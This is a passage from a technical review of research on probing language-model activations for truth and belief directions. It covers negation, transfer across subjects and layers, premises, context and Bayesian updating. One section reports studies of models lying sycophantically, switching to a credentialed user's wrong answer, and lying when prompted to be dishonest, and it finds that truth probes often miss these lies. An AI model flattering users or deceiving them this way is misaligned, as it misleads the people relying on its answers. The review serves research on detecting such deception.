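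Cues such as length and word frequency can predict truth by accident. If many of the cities in a dataset are Chinese, but the countries in its false statements are chosen evenly from around the world, a statement ending in "China" is more likely to be true. Length could predict truth if people wrote correct answers with qualifications and kept incorrect ones short. Word frequency could do so if the incorrect answers contained more obscure names.

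A simple check is to train a classifier on the surface cues alone. If length and word frequency already give 75% accuracy, a probe with 80% accuracy is weak evidence of anything beyond those cues. Researchers can also match the two groups on a surface cue. Lu compared wrong answers that the model accepted with length-matched correct answers that it rejected, and the verdict direction still had the advantage in every test.

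The strictest way to match true and false sentences is to build them from the same words. "Seventy-four is larger than sixty-one" is true, and swapping the two numbers makes it false without changing its length or the frequency of its words. A probe that responds only to which words are present would give both sentences the same score, while a probe that measures belief should score them differently if the model knows which number is larger.

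## Whether one direction works across subjects, negation and layers

If a model has one belief distribution and encodes it along one direction, a probe trained on statements about the locations of cities should also work on arithmetic, ethics and fiction. Herrmann and Levinstein require this uniformity of a belief-like representation. Researchers test it by training a probe on one set of statements and applying it unchanged to another.

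Successful transfer is evidence for a shared belief direction, but a probe that tracks a confound can transfer too. True statements about cities, sums and famous novels are all more widely accepted than false ones, so a probe that tracks common opinion would also work on all three.

Failed transfer is also ambiguous, because the model may have a general truth direction that the probe missed. Suppose each activation is two numbers. The first is about 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones on every subject, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second is about 2 for true statements about cities and −2 for false ones, but in arithmetic it is unrelated to truth and varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 3. A mass-mean probe trained on cities has the direction (1, 2), and its AUROC on arithmetic is only 0.59. The first number is a general truth direction, and using it alone would give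 an AUROC above 0.99.

### Negated statements

Negation is a useful test of transfer because it reverses a statement's truth value without changing its subject or the relevant facts. In early tests, Levinstein and Herrmann trained small neural networks, not linear probes, on affirmative statements in LLaMA 30B. These probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, a subject left out of training, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated scientific facts. A probe with the same accuracy on affirmative statements that ignored the word "not" would have got about 18% of the negated ones right, so these probes were wrong more often than right, but less often than if they had ignored negation entirely. Accuracy rose only to between 53% and 60% when the training data also included the affirmative versions of the test facts and 550 negated statements about companies.

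Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the reversal with two directions. A general truth direction, g, points from false to true for every statement. A polarity-sensitive direction, r, does so only for affirmative statements. For negated ones, it points the opposite way. After subtracting the average activation for each set of statements, they approximate what is left as

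τg + τpr

where τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones.

| Statement | τ | p | Activation, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | g + r |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | 1 | −g − r |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | g − r |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | −g + r |

A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements has the direction g + r. It scores a true negated statement as (g + r)·(g − r) = |g|² − |r|² and a false one as |r|² − |g|². So the probe transfers to negated statements if g is longer than r, performs at chance if they are equally long, and scores false negated statements above true ones if r is longer.

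Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, using affirmative and negated statements on six subjects. When they held out one subject at a time, a classifier based on g was 93.9% accurate on the held-out subject. Ordinary logistic regression was 94.5% accurate, so a standard probe can handle negation if its training data include negated statements. On statements joined by "and" or "or", which neither classifier had seen, accuracy fell to 75.1% for the classifier based on g and 70.2% for logistic regression.

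After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. They inferred that the model also has features that correlate with truth only within a particular subject.

### The reversal depends on the layer

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* repeated the analysis at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, its AUROC was near 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered in the middle layers.

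The lengths of g and r explain this well. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more than the polarity-sensitive one, whose share was shrinking. The two-dimensional picture therefore seems to describe a stage in the model's processing rather than its final representation of truth.

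The paper interprets the early probes as mainly capturing polarity. But a probe that detected only the word "not" would have an AUROC of 0.5 on negated statements, because all of them contain it. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe separates true from false statements almost perfectly but scores the false ones higher. It may be detecting whether the city and the country belong together, before the model has combined this with "not". A researcher who chose layer 4 for its accuracy on affirmative statements would not see this problem.

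Directions fitted at middle layers can also fail on negated statements. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B at layer 14 of 28. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, while a general direction reached 0.954 on the negated ones.

Probes seem to transfer better from affirmative statements to negations in larger models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six subjects and tested them on the negations. The probes transferred on none of the subjects in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. This count is lenient because any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success. The results also depend on the choice of layer. For the two versions of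 Llama-3.1-8B, they used layers 12 and 13, close to where the two directions are equally strong.

They attribute the failures to the models, which they think represent truth inconsistently. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, attribute the failures to the probes, because neural-network probes retrained on negated statements worked as well as before. These results are compatible. If true and false negated statements differ along g − r, a new probe can find that direction, while a probe trained on g + r may fail on negated statements.

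### Counting and arithmetic

A model can judge a claim about a city's location by recalling one fact, but it has to work out the answer for other claims. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that probes could first detect truth in the early to middle layers for simple facts and in much later layers for arithmetic. Probes did almost perfectly on claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". A model can check these without counting, because they are true whenever both cities are in France. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on five-city lists had an AUROC of only 0.82, and one trained on two-city lists had 0.57. Most of the decline had already appeared with three cities.

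Probes trained on arithmetic showed a similar limit. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had an average AUROC of 0.96 on facts about cities, even though the two subjects have almost nothing in common. But probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

These failures are weak evidence against a global belief distribution. The model may not have finished the calculation by the last token, in which case there is no belief for the probe to find. Similarly, a person who hears "(37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13" may have no opinion until they work it out. To check this, researchers would need to know whether the model can answer the question without writing out its reasoning, but the study did not analyse the models' answers. The harder statements about cities are also longer, which could affect the probes.

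### Asking whether a statement is correct

The same study put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and the word "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, probes trained on these prompts were almost at right angles to those trained on plain statements, and the plain-statement probes did much worse on activations from the prompts at some layers. Different wordings of the question produced similar directions. When "Answer:" was removed and the question kept, the directions stayed close to those for plain statements.

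This suggests that the effect comes from the model being about to answer. A probe that reads the activation at "Answer:" may be detecting the verdict the model is about to give, which shows what it will assent to but not necessarily what it believes. If the model represents that verdict the same way across subjects, this would also explain why some probes transferred better in this format. For example, probes trained on two-operation arithmetic transferred weakly to facts about cities when the prompts were plain statements, but reached 0.96 when the model was prompted for a judgement. The "Answer:" cue is not the whole explanation, though, because the directions changed less when an irrelevant sentence came before the statement and "Answer:" came after it.

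### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that a model has many truth directions at once. Some work on every subject, some on one, and others on several. They tested this mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with five types of truth:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
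- logical, such as what follows from "A implies B" and "B implies C"
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical, where the model calls an action wrong or not wrong

Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the other four. A probe trained on definitions, for instance, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. A global belief distribution predicts this kind of transfer.

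The probes failed on two sets of lies, with AUROCs of about 0.55. To test sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues first asked the model multiple-choice science questions to establish what it believed. They then asked again after a user with impressive credentials had suggested an answer, and counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. But the user may sometimes have persuaded the model, in which case its answer would not be a lie.

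In the other set, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user now expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues label true statements as lies. A probe trained on this set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth, well below chance.

A belief probe should have an AUROC near 0 on these "honesty" labels, because if the model still believes that Paris is in France while it pretends to be dishonest, the probe should give the statement a high score. A probe for honesty in context should have an AUROC near 1. The actual value of about 0.55 fits neither, so the instruction must have changed what the probes measure.

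### What joint training shows

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it performed well on each, including both kinds of lying. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training probes on single domains had not recovered it.

But this general direction can't measure belief, because to do well on all the sets, the probe has to classify "Paris is in France" as truthful in an ordinary prompt and as a lie when the user has asked for falsehoods. The direction may instead measure honesty, or whether the model is doing what the user expects.

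Joint training can also succeed without any shared feature, as Ying and colleagues mention. If one number in the activation tracks truth about cities and another tracks truth in arithmetic, a probe that adds them will work on both subjects. A stronger test is to train a probe on many domains and apply it to one left out of training. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined whether such a probe reflects factual awareness or only patterns in particular datasets. Ying and colleagues report that, in that study, probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% in accuracy on new ones, while training on more than 40 datasets gave robust transfer across tasks. This is better evidence that the domains share a feature, though that feature could still be a confound.

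### Finding general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues looked for the full range of directions by training a probe on all domains, removing its direction from the activations and repeating the process. The first five directions all worked across domains. They then removed the general directions and those shared by several domains, and trained probes on individual domains. The resulting directions were accurate on their own domain and close to chance on the others.

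They also erased the information that predicts one type of truth and trained new probes on what remained. The new probes still worked on the domain they were trained on but transferred to only some of the others, so some directions must be shared by several types of truth but not all.

This differs from Burns's example of 20 copies of one feature, because copies would all transfer to the same domains. But directions specific to one domain need not represent truth. A language model wrote the statements for four of the five types, and it may have worded its false statements about fiction in a distinctive way that it didn't use in its false definitions. A probe can use such wording to separate true from false statements in one domain only.

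### A measure that predicts transfer

Researchers often compare two probes by the ordinary cosine similarity of their directions, and take a value near 0 as a sign of separate truth features. Ying and colleagues found that this predicts transfer only moderately well, with an R² of 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect linear prediction. They replaced it with the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which had an R² of 0.98:

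similarity = (a·Σb) / √((a·Σa)(b·Σb))

Here a is the direction of the transferred probe, b is the direction of a probe trained on the test domain, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Multiplying by Σ gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot. In an activation with 8,192 numbers, most of the variation lies along fewer than 200 directions. Large differences between two probes in the remaining directions need not affect their scores.

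For example, the probe directions a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8, so they point in largely opposite directions. If the first coordinate of the activations has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1 and the two are uncorrelated, the Mahalanobis similarity is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9) = 0.83. The probes give similar scores because both give the first coordinate the same weight, and it varies far more than the second.

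The formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes the R² of 0.98 less surprising. Every domain's own probe was nearly perfect, so a transferred probe whose scores correlate closely with that probe's scores will also match the labels. The measure is a good way to compare directions, but it doesn't explain why two domains share a direction. It also requires a probe trained on the test domain, so researchers can't use it to predict transfer to questions that nobody can label.

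It does weaken some of the evidence for separate truth features. For instance, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* finds near right angles between probes using ordinary cosine similarity, so the drops in AUROC are more informative than the angles.

### Steering along general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues also tested whether these directions affect a model's answers. They steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along domain-specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, which raises the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. Steering along the general direction reduced the difference by 0.07, which lowers those odds by about 7%.

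One explanation is that the model uses the specific directions, and the general one is only a combination of them that a probe can read. However, the questions were all factual, which favours directions from factual datasets. The general direction also came partly from sycophancy data, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. Because the effects were so small and the training data didn't match the test, the comparison doesn't rule out that models use a general truth direction.

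Training a model to be a chat assistant can change how directions relate. Probes trained on four of the truth types detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. A truth probe validated on a base model may therefore need new tests after further training.

### Rewording and damaged text

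A global belief distribution should give a claim the same value however it is worded. Haller and colleagues altered true and false statements by adding typos and stray punctuation, using unusual word order ("Much to learn, you still have") and translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so training on different text can't explain a poor result.

For Llama 3.1 8B on simple facts, the AUROC started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the text became less predictable to the model. Linear and neural-network probes declined at similar rates, while the model's own "true" or "false" answers declined faster. The largest model tested, Llama 3.1 70B, was the least robust, whereas Bao and colleagues found that larger models were more consistent under negation.

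Typing errors are an imperfect test of belief because they can hide what a sentence claims. If an error makes a city's name unreadable, uncertainty about the sentence is reasonable. A good translation keeps the claim readable. Translation still reduced the AUROC, even though it didn't make the text measurably less predictable, which is stronger evidence that the truth signal depends on form. Haller and colleagues note that ordinary paraphrases would be even more natural, but are hard to produce automatically without changing the meaning.

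### True, false and neither

Using a single direction also assumes that falsehood is the opposite of truth. Across 16 models and three datasets, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the two have separate directions, which span a subspace, rather than being simple opposites. A statement can therefore score low on "true" without scoring high on "false", for example if it concerns something the model has never encountered. An ordinary probe can't represent this, and might give such a statement 0.5, the same score as a claim for which the model has equally strong evidence on both sides.

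The labels for such statements also affect the probe. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) train a probe to separate true statements from all others, then relabel the statements that are neither true nor false and measure how far the probe's boundary moves. If it moves a lot, an ordinary statement's score depends partly on how researchers label unfamiliar ones.

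Vicidomini suggests that the number of directions a model needs depends on how accurately it can reproduce the facts. He took pairs of true and false statements that differ in one word and found the direction along which their activations differ most. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this direction had an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs about well-known facts, against 0.989 for a logistic regression probe. On more obscure facts, of which the model could complete only 32% correctly, the direction had an AUROC of 0.792 and the probe 0.854, so the gap grew only from 0.051 to 0.062. The gap rose to 0.203 when he mixed these obscure facts with questions about common misconceptions.

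The second jump suggests that mixed material has a greater effect than missing knowledge. Results from 14 models also only partly support the knowledge account. The gap was smaller in the more knowledgeable of two Llama models, but slightly larger in the more knowledgeable of two Granite models.

A more basic problem with reading the gap as a number of dimensions is that a logistic regression probe also uses just one direction. It may do better because its direction cancels out unrelated variation, as in the earlier example with formality, and not because it combines several truth signals. The results show that the direction of greatest difference is often a poor probe, especially for mixed material, but not how many directions the model uses to represent truth.

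### Whether the probability transfers too

A belief probe also has to give the right probabilities on a new subject, which AUROC doesn't test. Bürger and colleagues found that different kinds of statement needed different cut-offs. They also found that longer statements had activations closer to the middle of the truth direction, and corrected for this by multiplying each projection by the square root of the number of tokens.

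If that correction is right, a statement with four times as many tokens has half the projection. For a probe with no bias term, this could lower the sum from 1.5 to 0.75 and the score from 0.82 to 0.68, even though the model might be equally sure of both statements.

Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements, applied them to questions and answers, and measured both ranking and calibration. Adding example questions to the prompt generally improved the ranking but made the probabilities less accurate on some datasets. The probes were still useful for filtering. On trivia questions, 55.3% of the model's sampled answers were correct, compared with 64.1% of those that a probe scored above 0.5. Roughly one in three answers that passed this filter was still wrong, so a score above 0.5 is not enough to establish how far to trust an answer.

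### One direction, a family or separate features

The results so far could come from one belief direction that researchers have measured badly, from a family of directions that cover different ranges of subjects, or from a separate feature for each domain.

Entirely separate features are the least plausible explanation, because we would not then expect probes trained on arithmetic to work on cities, or probes trained on definitions to work on fiction. Bao and colleagues even found that probes trained on simple statements generally ranked answers to exam questions better than probes trained on the exam questions themselves. The probes also cannot have created the separation on their own, because when Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, AUROCs for statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

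A single direction that probes measure badly explains much of their trouble with negation, because the general direction becomes dominant in the middle layers and training on both affirmative and negated statements helps to isolate it. A single direction doesn't explain why probes can still separate true from false statements about cities after the general directions are gone, unless the probes are then relying on confounds.

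A family of directions fits the results best. It can account for both broad transfer and failures on particular kinds of statement, and not every direction has to affect the model's answers. Some of the directions may track common opinion, the verdict the model is about to give or a quirk of one dataset rather than belief.

A model could have several belief directions and still have one global belief distribution, as long as the directions agree about each claim. To test this, researchers could train one probe on medicine and another on geography, calibrate both, and apply them to claims that involve both subjects, such as "Malaria is common in Norway". If the model has one belief distribution and the probes measure it, they should give each claim the same probability, even when the model is wrong about it.

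## How premises in the prompt should change a probe's score

A belief probe's score for a claim should change when the prompt contains evidence about the claim. In the earlier example, a model gives "the street is wet" a probability of 0.5, which becomes 0.9 if it rained in the last hour and 0.1 if it didn't. A report of rain should raise the score, and evidence against a wet street should lower it. A remark about the height of Mount Everest, or a line of random letters, should leave it at 0.5.

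If the prompt denies a premise, for example by calling "it rained in the last hour" incorrect, the model can again either accept what the prompt asserts or rely on its own view, and both responses are defensible:

| Text before "the street is wet" | Score if the model accepts the text | Score if it relies on its own view of the rain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "It rained in the last hour" is correct | 0.9 | 0.5 |
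| "It rained in the last hour" is incorrect | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Unrelated or scrambled text | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A prompt can also shift a model's probabilities without fully determining them. If the denial lowers the model's probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.2, the score should be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

The better response depends on what the model has learned and what the task is. If a model has high confidence that December is a winter month in New York, it is reasonable for it to ignore a prompt that denies this. But Bao and colleagues point out that following a false passage is acceptable when the task is to summarise it or answer questions about it, though not when the task is to determine what is true.

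### Schouten and colleagues' test

Schouten and colleagues tested probes this way on Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and two versions of OLMo-7B, one of them trained to follow instructions. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than current ones.

Each prompt contains one or more premises followed by a hypothesis, and labels each of them "correct" or "incorrect". Labelling a statement "incorrect" avoids a problem with ordinary negation, since "four children are not playing in some water" still suggests that there are four children. The probe reads the activation at the full stop after the hypothesis's label.

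The examples came from two datasets. One of them, EntailmentBank, is based on school science questions, such as whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in that hemisphere's winter, and the hypothesis is one of the two answers. The premises support the right answer and contradict the wrong one, but the model may know the answer without them.

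SNLI consists of descriptions of pictures. A premise might be "Four children are playing in some water" and the hypothesis "The children are wet". The model isn't given the picture, so it has to rely on the premise. However, the label can often be guessed from the hypothesis's wording alone. If a probe had learned only to use that wording, its score would not change as it should when the premise changed.

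Schouten and colleagues used logistic regression, mass-mean probes, CCS and a more stable variant of CCS that they devised. They trained each kind of probe once on hypotheses alone and once on hypotheses that followed affirmed premises. The score for a hypothesis on its own combines the version that the prompt calls correct, h⁺, with the version that it calls incorrect, h⁻:

p(h) = ½[1 − p(h⁻) + p(h⁺)]

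If some text raises both p(h⁺) and p(h⁻) by 0.1, the combined score stays the same. Text changes the score only if it shifts the two probabilities by different amounts.

The premise effect, PE, is the change in the score when an affirmed premise, q⁺, comes before the hypothesis:

PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h)

Its average absolute size is the probe's premise sensitivity. Four error scores then express other changes as multiples of PE. Here q⁻ is the denied premise:

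- E1 = |p(h; scrambled premise) − p(h)| / |PE|
- E2 = |p(h; unrelated premise) − p(h)| / |PE|
- E3 = max{[p(h; q⁻) − p(h)] / PE, 0}
- E4 = |p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺)| / |PE|

E1 and E2 should both be 0. A value of 1 means the irrelevant text moved the score as far as the real premise did.

E3 is above 0 when the denied premise moves the score in the same direction as the affirmed one. This can't happen if the model accepts whatever the prompt asserts and has a single probability function, because P(H) must lie between P(H|Q) and P(H|not Q). E4 measures how much the score depends on whether the prompt affirms or denies the premise. It should be 0 if the model relies on its own view. For a model that accepts the reports about rain, PE is 0.4, E3 is 0 and E4 is |0.1 − 0.9| / 0.4 = 2.

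### Why E3 and E4 cannot both be zero

Let r be the effect of the denied premise divided by the effect of the affirmed one:

r = [p(h; q⁻) − p(h)] / PE

Then E3 = max(r, 0). Since p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺) equals PE × (r − 1), E4 = |r − 1|. If r is 0 or negative, E3 is 0 and E4 is at least 1. If r is 1, E3 is 1 and E4 is 0. The two errors add up to 1 when r is between 0 and 1, and to more than 1 when r is above 1. A low E3 therefore suggests that the model accepts the prompt, and a low E4 suggests that it relies on its own view. If the sum is well above 1, the scores fit neither response perfectly, unless r is negative, in which case E3 is 0.

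However, if a model has a single probability function and relies entirely on its own view of the premise, its score should be P(H) with or without the premise. PE is then 0, so none of the four ratios is defined. E4 can be 0 only if the premise moves the score, and moves it equally whether the prompt affirms or denies it.

A model might behave this way if the premise leads it to use information it already had. For example, a prompt that calls "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" incorrect could still help the model work out when New York has its shortest days. This is sensible, but the model isn't conditioning on new evidence.

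### Scrambled text moved the score as much as real premises

These are the results for logistic regression on EntailmentBank in Llama-2-7B, at the most accurate layer for each kind of training. The last column uses the model's own probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" instead of a probe.

| | Probe trained without premises | Probe trained with premises | Model's own output |
|---|---|---|---|
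| Accuracy after an affirmed premise | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Mean score with no premise | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean score after a supporting premise | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Mean score after a contradicting premise | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| E1 (scrambled) | 1.04 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| E2 (unrelated) | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| E3 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| E4 | 1.36 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

Premises still moved the score of the probe trained without them in the right direction, so the score doesn't depend on the hypothesis alone. But text with every word's letters replaced by random ones moved the score 1.04 times as far as the real premise did, and unrelated text moved it 0.90 times as far.

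The error scores are trimmed means over examples, which leave out the most extreme values, and they can't be calculated from the mean scores in the table. For instance, 0.50 is the average for right and wrong answers combined. If right answers averaged 0.65 and wrong ones 0.35, a supporting premise would raise the score of a right answer by 0.13, not 0.28. Small premise effects also inflate the ratios. A hypothesis that already scores 0.97 can rise by at most 0.03, so scrambled text that lowers its score by 0.03 gives an E1 of at least 1.

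E1 also measures the size of a change regardless of its direction. If scrambled text raised half the scores and lowered the other half by the same amount, the average would stay the same and most hypotheses might remain on the correct side of 0.5. The probe could still be a useful classifier, but its scores would be poor measures of the model's degree of belief.

Some of the "unrelated" premises in EntailmentBank may reasonably affect the score, because they are distractors that the dataset's creators had ranked as potentially relevant. SNLI provides a cleaner test because its unrelated premises describe a different picture. Logistic regression trained without premises had an E2 of 1.13 and an E1 of 0.91 on SNLI, so EntailmentBank's distractors don't explain the problem.

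The corresponding EntailmentBank probe did no better in the larger model, Llama-2-13B. It was also 93% accurate, but its E1 was 1.80 and its E2 was 1.45.

### What training with premises changes

Training the Llama-2-7B probe with premises halved E1, from 1.04 to 0.52, and reduced E2 from 0.90 to 0.58. These ratios could have fallen because irrelevant text moved the new probe's scores less, or because real premises moved them more. If right answers averaged 0.65 without premises for both probes, the effect of a supporting premise would have roughly doubled, from 0.13 to 0.27. That alone would halve E1, even if scrambled text moved the scores as much as before. Researchers should report the raw changes in score as well as the ratios.

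Training with premises also changes what a probe can learn. In these training examples, the correct label always agrees with the premise, so a probe can succeed by detecting whether the hypothesis fits the text before it. SNLI's labels indicate only this fit. Such a probe could help check whether a summary matches its source, but it might give a high score to a claim that fits a false passage, even if the model believes neither the claim nor the passage.

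Probing a different layer doesn't isolate the belief a model had before it read the premise. In Llama-2-7B, Schouten and colleagues found no layer at which probes were more accurate than chance and their scores were unaffected by the premises. They infer that the model does not represent its prior beliefs fully independently of the context.

### Denied premises

On EntailmentBank, the low E3 and high E4 suggest that the Llama-2-7B probes mostly responded as if the model accepted the denial. The SNLI results are harder to explain. With logistic regression trained without premises, hypotheses that followed from the description had a mean score of 0.67 when the prompt called the description correct and 0.75 when the prompt called it incorrect. For hypotheses that contradicted the description, the mean scores were 0.32 and 0.24.

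A denied description therefore had a larger effect than an affirmed one, in the same direction. The model had no access to the picture, so it had no independent information that could justify this. The probe seems to have detected whether the two sentences fit together without properly accounting for the word "incorrect". In Llama-2-13B, the mean scores for hypotheses that followed from the description were 0.68 and 0.66, so affirming or denying the description again made little difference.

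Schouten and colleagues suspect that patterns in the wording of the hypotheses affected the logistic regression probe. Training with premises put the two scores in the right order but only partly solved the problem. In Llama-2-7B, supported hypotheses scored 0.93 after an affirmed description but still scored 0.77 after a denied one.

Instruction tuning may also affect how a model treats premises. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version responded much more strongly than the base version to whether the prompt affirmed or denied the premise. Schouten and colleagues suggest that this training makes a model more likely to represent the prompt's assertions as true. A user's claim and an established fact could then have similar effects on the probe's score.

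### How context changes the truth direction

*How Context Shapes Truth* examines the directions themselves in four newer but fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. It gives each model four prompts per statement, telling it to support or refute the statement, with or without a relevant passage. Either the supporting or the refuting response is true, and the other is false. The truth vector is the activation just before the true response minus the activation just before the false one.

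The study compares the truth vector with context, v_c, and without it, v_n, using the angle between them and the ratio of their lengths:

θ = arccos[(v_c · v_n) / (|v_c| |v_n|)]

relative magnitude = |v_c| / |v_n|

For a probe that uses the direction of v_n, context multiplies the separation between the true and false responses along that direction by relative magnitude × cos θ. If a passage makes the vector 20% longer but turns it by 60 degrees, the separation falls to 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 of its original size.

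In all four models, the angle was close to 90 degrees in early layers and then fell sharply, though never to zero. It reached its minimum around layer 15 in Llama and Mistral and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller models, then stayed level or rose again, depending on the model and dataset. Unrelated directions are also usually nearly at right angles, so the early angles may not mean that context has changed how the model represents truth. Probes were usually inaccurate in those layers too, so there may have been no clear truth direction for the context to rotate.

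Context usually lengthened the truth vector, with the largest increases in the middle layers. At the final layer, the vector was 0.85 to 1.34 times as long with context as without it, depending on the model and dataset. So context often increased the separation between the two responses, but sometimes reduced it.

### Context that contradicts what the model learned

A passage that contradicts the model's stored knowledge should change its beliefs more than one that confirms it, if the model trusts both. *How Context Shapes Truth* finds that contradictory passages consistently turned the truth vector further than confirming ones. In Llama's final layer, contradictory passages turned it 22 degrees more than random letters did and 13 degrees more than passages from other statements. Confirming passages turned it only 2 degrees more than random letters and 10 degrees less than passages from other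 statements.

A small effect from agreeing passages makes sense, because they give little reason for the model's belief to change. But an angle can't be negative, so the passages from other statements must have turned the vector by at least 10 degrees. Irrelevant text therefore affected the direction in this newer model too.

In Llama and Mistral, relevant text often turned the vector further than irrelevant text did, while in the two smaller models it more often made the vector longer. The paper suggests that smaller models have less room to represent different contexts as separate directions. It tested only four models, from different families, so it's hard to tell whether size is the cause.

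The comparison of contradictory and agreeing passages has two further weaknesses. The passages were designed around the knowledge of larger models, so the models in this study may not have known some of the facts. The study also kept only statements for which the model followed all the instructions. With contradictory passages, Llama did so for 51% of statements, and these may not be typical.

A more basic problem with interpreting the angle as a change in belief is that neither the angle nor the relative magnitude depends on whether the statement is true. If someone mislabels a true statement as false, the true and false responses swap places, which reverses both v_c and v_n and leaves both measurements unchanged. The measurements may partly reflect how context changes the model's representation of an instruction to say "yes" or "no".

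The study's mass-mean probes were reasonably accurate, but that isn't evidence that its angles measure truth. The probes average over many statements. When about half the statements are true, the difference between "yes" and "no" largely cancels out, leaving a direction for truth. The study calculates each angle for a single statement before averaging, so the same difference doesn't cancel out.

Finally, an angle can't show whether a score moved in the right direction. If a passage raises the scores of both responses equally, the truth vector doesn't change. The angle also correlated only weakly with changes in the model's probabilities for "True" and "False". These results are a good reason to test a probe on statements with context before using it on them, but they don't show that the model updates its beliefs.

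### How far the score should move

Conditioning determines the size of a change as well as its direction, and the size depends on how much evidence the model already has. If an observer starts out considering every bias of a coin equally likely, then after k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1) / (n + 2). This is 0.5 after one head in two tosses and also after 20 heads in 40. One more head raises the first probability to 3/5 = 0.60 but the second only to 22/43 = 0.51. So even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.5 doesn't show how firmly the model holds the belief.

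Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this firmness from the answers and token probabilities of nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave each model the results of some coin tosses, then added new results and calculated how strongly its prediction depended on each set. For an ideal observer with 64 earlier tosses and 16 new ones, the proportion of heads in the earlier set has four times as much influence as the proportion in the new set. Multiplying this ratio by the number of new tosses, 16, gives the earlier evidence a weight of 64 tosses.

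How much weight the models gave the same evidence depended on how the prompt presented it. When the prompt listed all 64 outcomes, the models treated them as worth 20 to 53 new tosses. When it gave only the totals, the range was 9 to 151. The largest model was no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the counts while reasoning, the weight was between 58 and 67 in either format.

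This is good evidence that the models could calculate the right update but often didn't without reasoning. A belief probe that read the activation before any reasoning might correctly show the same uneven updating. If we compared its score only with the ideal posterior, we would then underrate the probe.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with an exact posterior in a task where the model recommends flights and learns a user's preferences over five rounds. The models were three versions of Gemma-2 9B: the original, one trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and one trained on the user's true choices. Linear probes estimated the probability of each possible preference, and the researchers measured how far these estimates diverged from the ideal assistant's,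 with 0 meaning a perfect match.

The best divergences were 0.25 before the last choice and 0.35 after it for the model trained on the ideal recommendations, and 0.40 and 0.45 for the model trained on true choices. Probes found no comparable signal in the original model. In both fine-tuned models, the probes' estimates didn't depend on the order of the evidence, as Bayes' rule requires here, and they responded appropriately when some of the user's choices were random.

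The probes learned from the ideal assistant's probabilities, so some of the match may come from their training. But this can't explain why they did so much worse on the original model. Fine-tuning evidently added information about the user's preferences to the activations, at least for this task. A closer match between the probes' estimates and the ideal ones did not predict a closer match between the model's choices and the ideal assistant's, so it's less clear that the probes had found the beliefs behind the model's choices.

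### Telling a bad probe from an incoherent model

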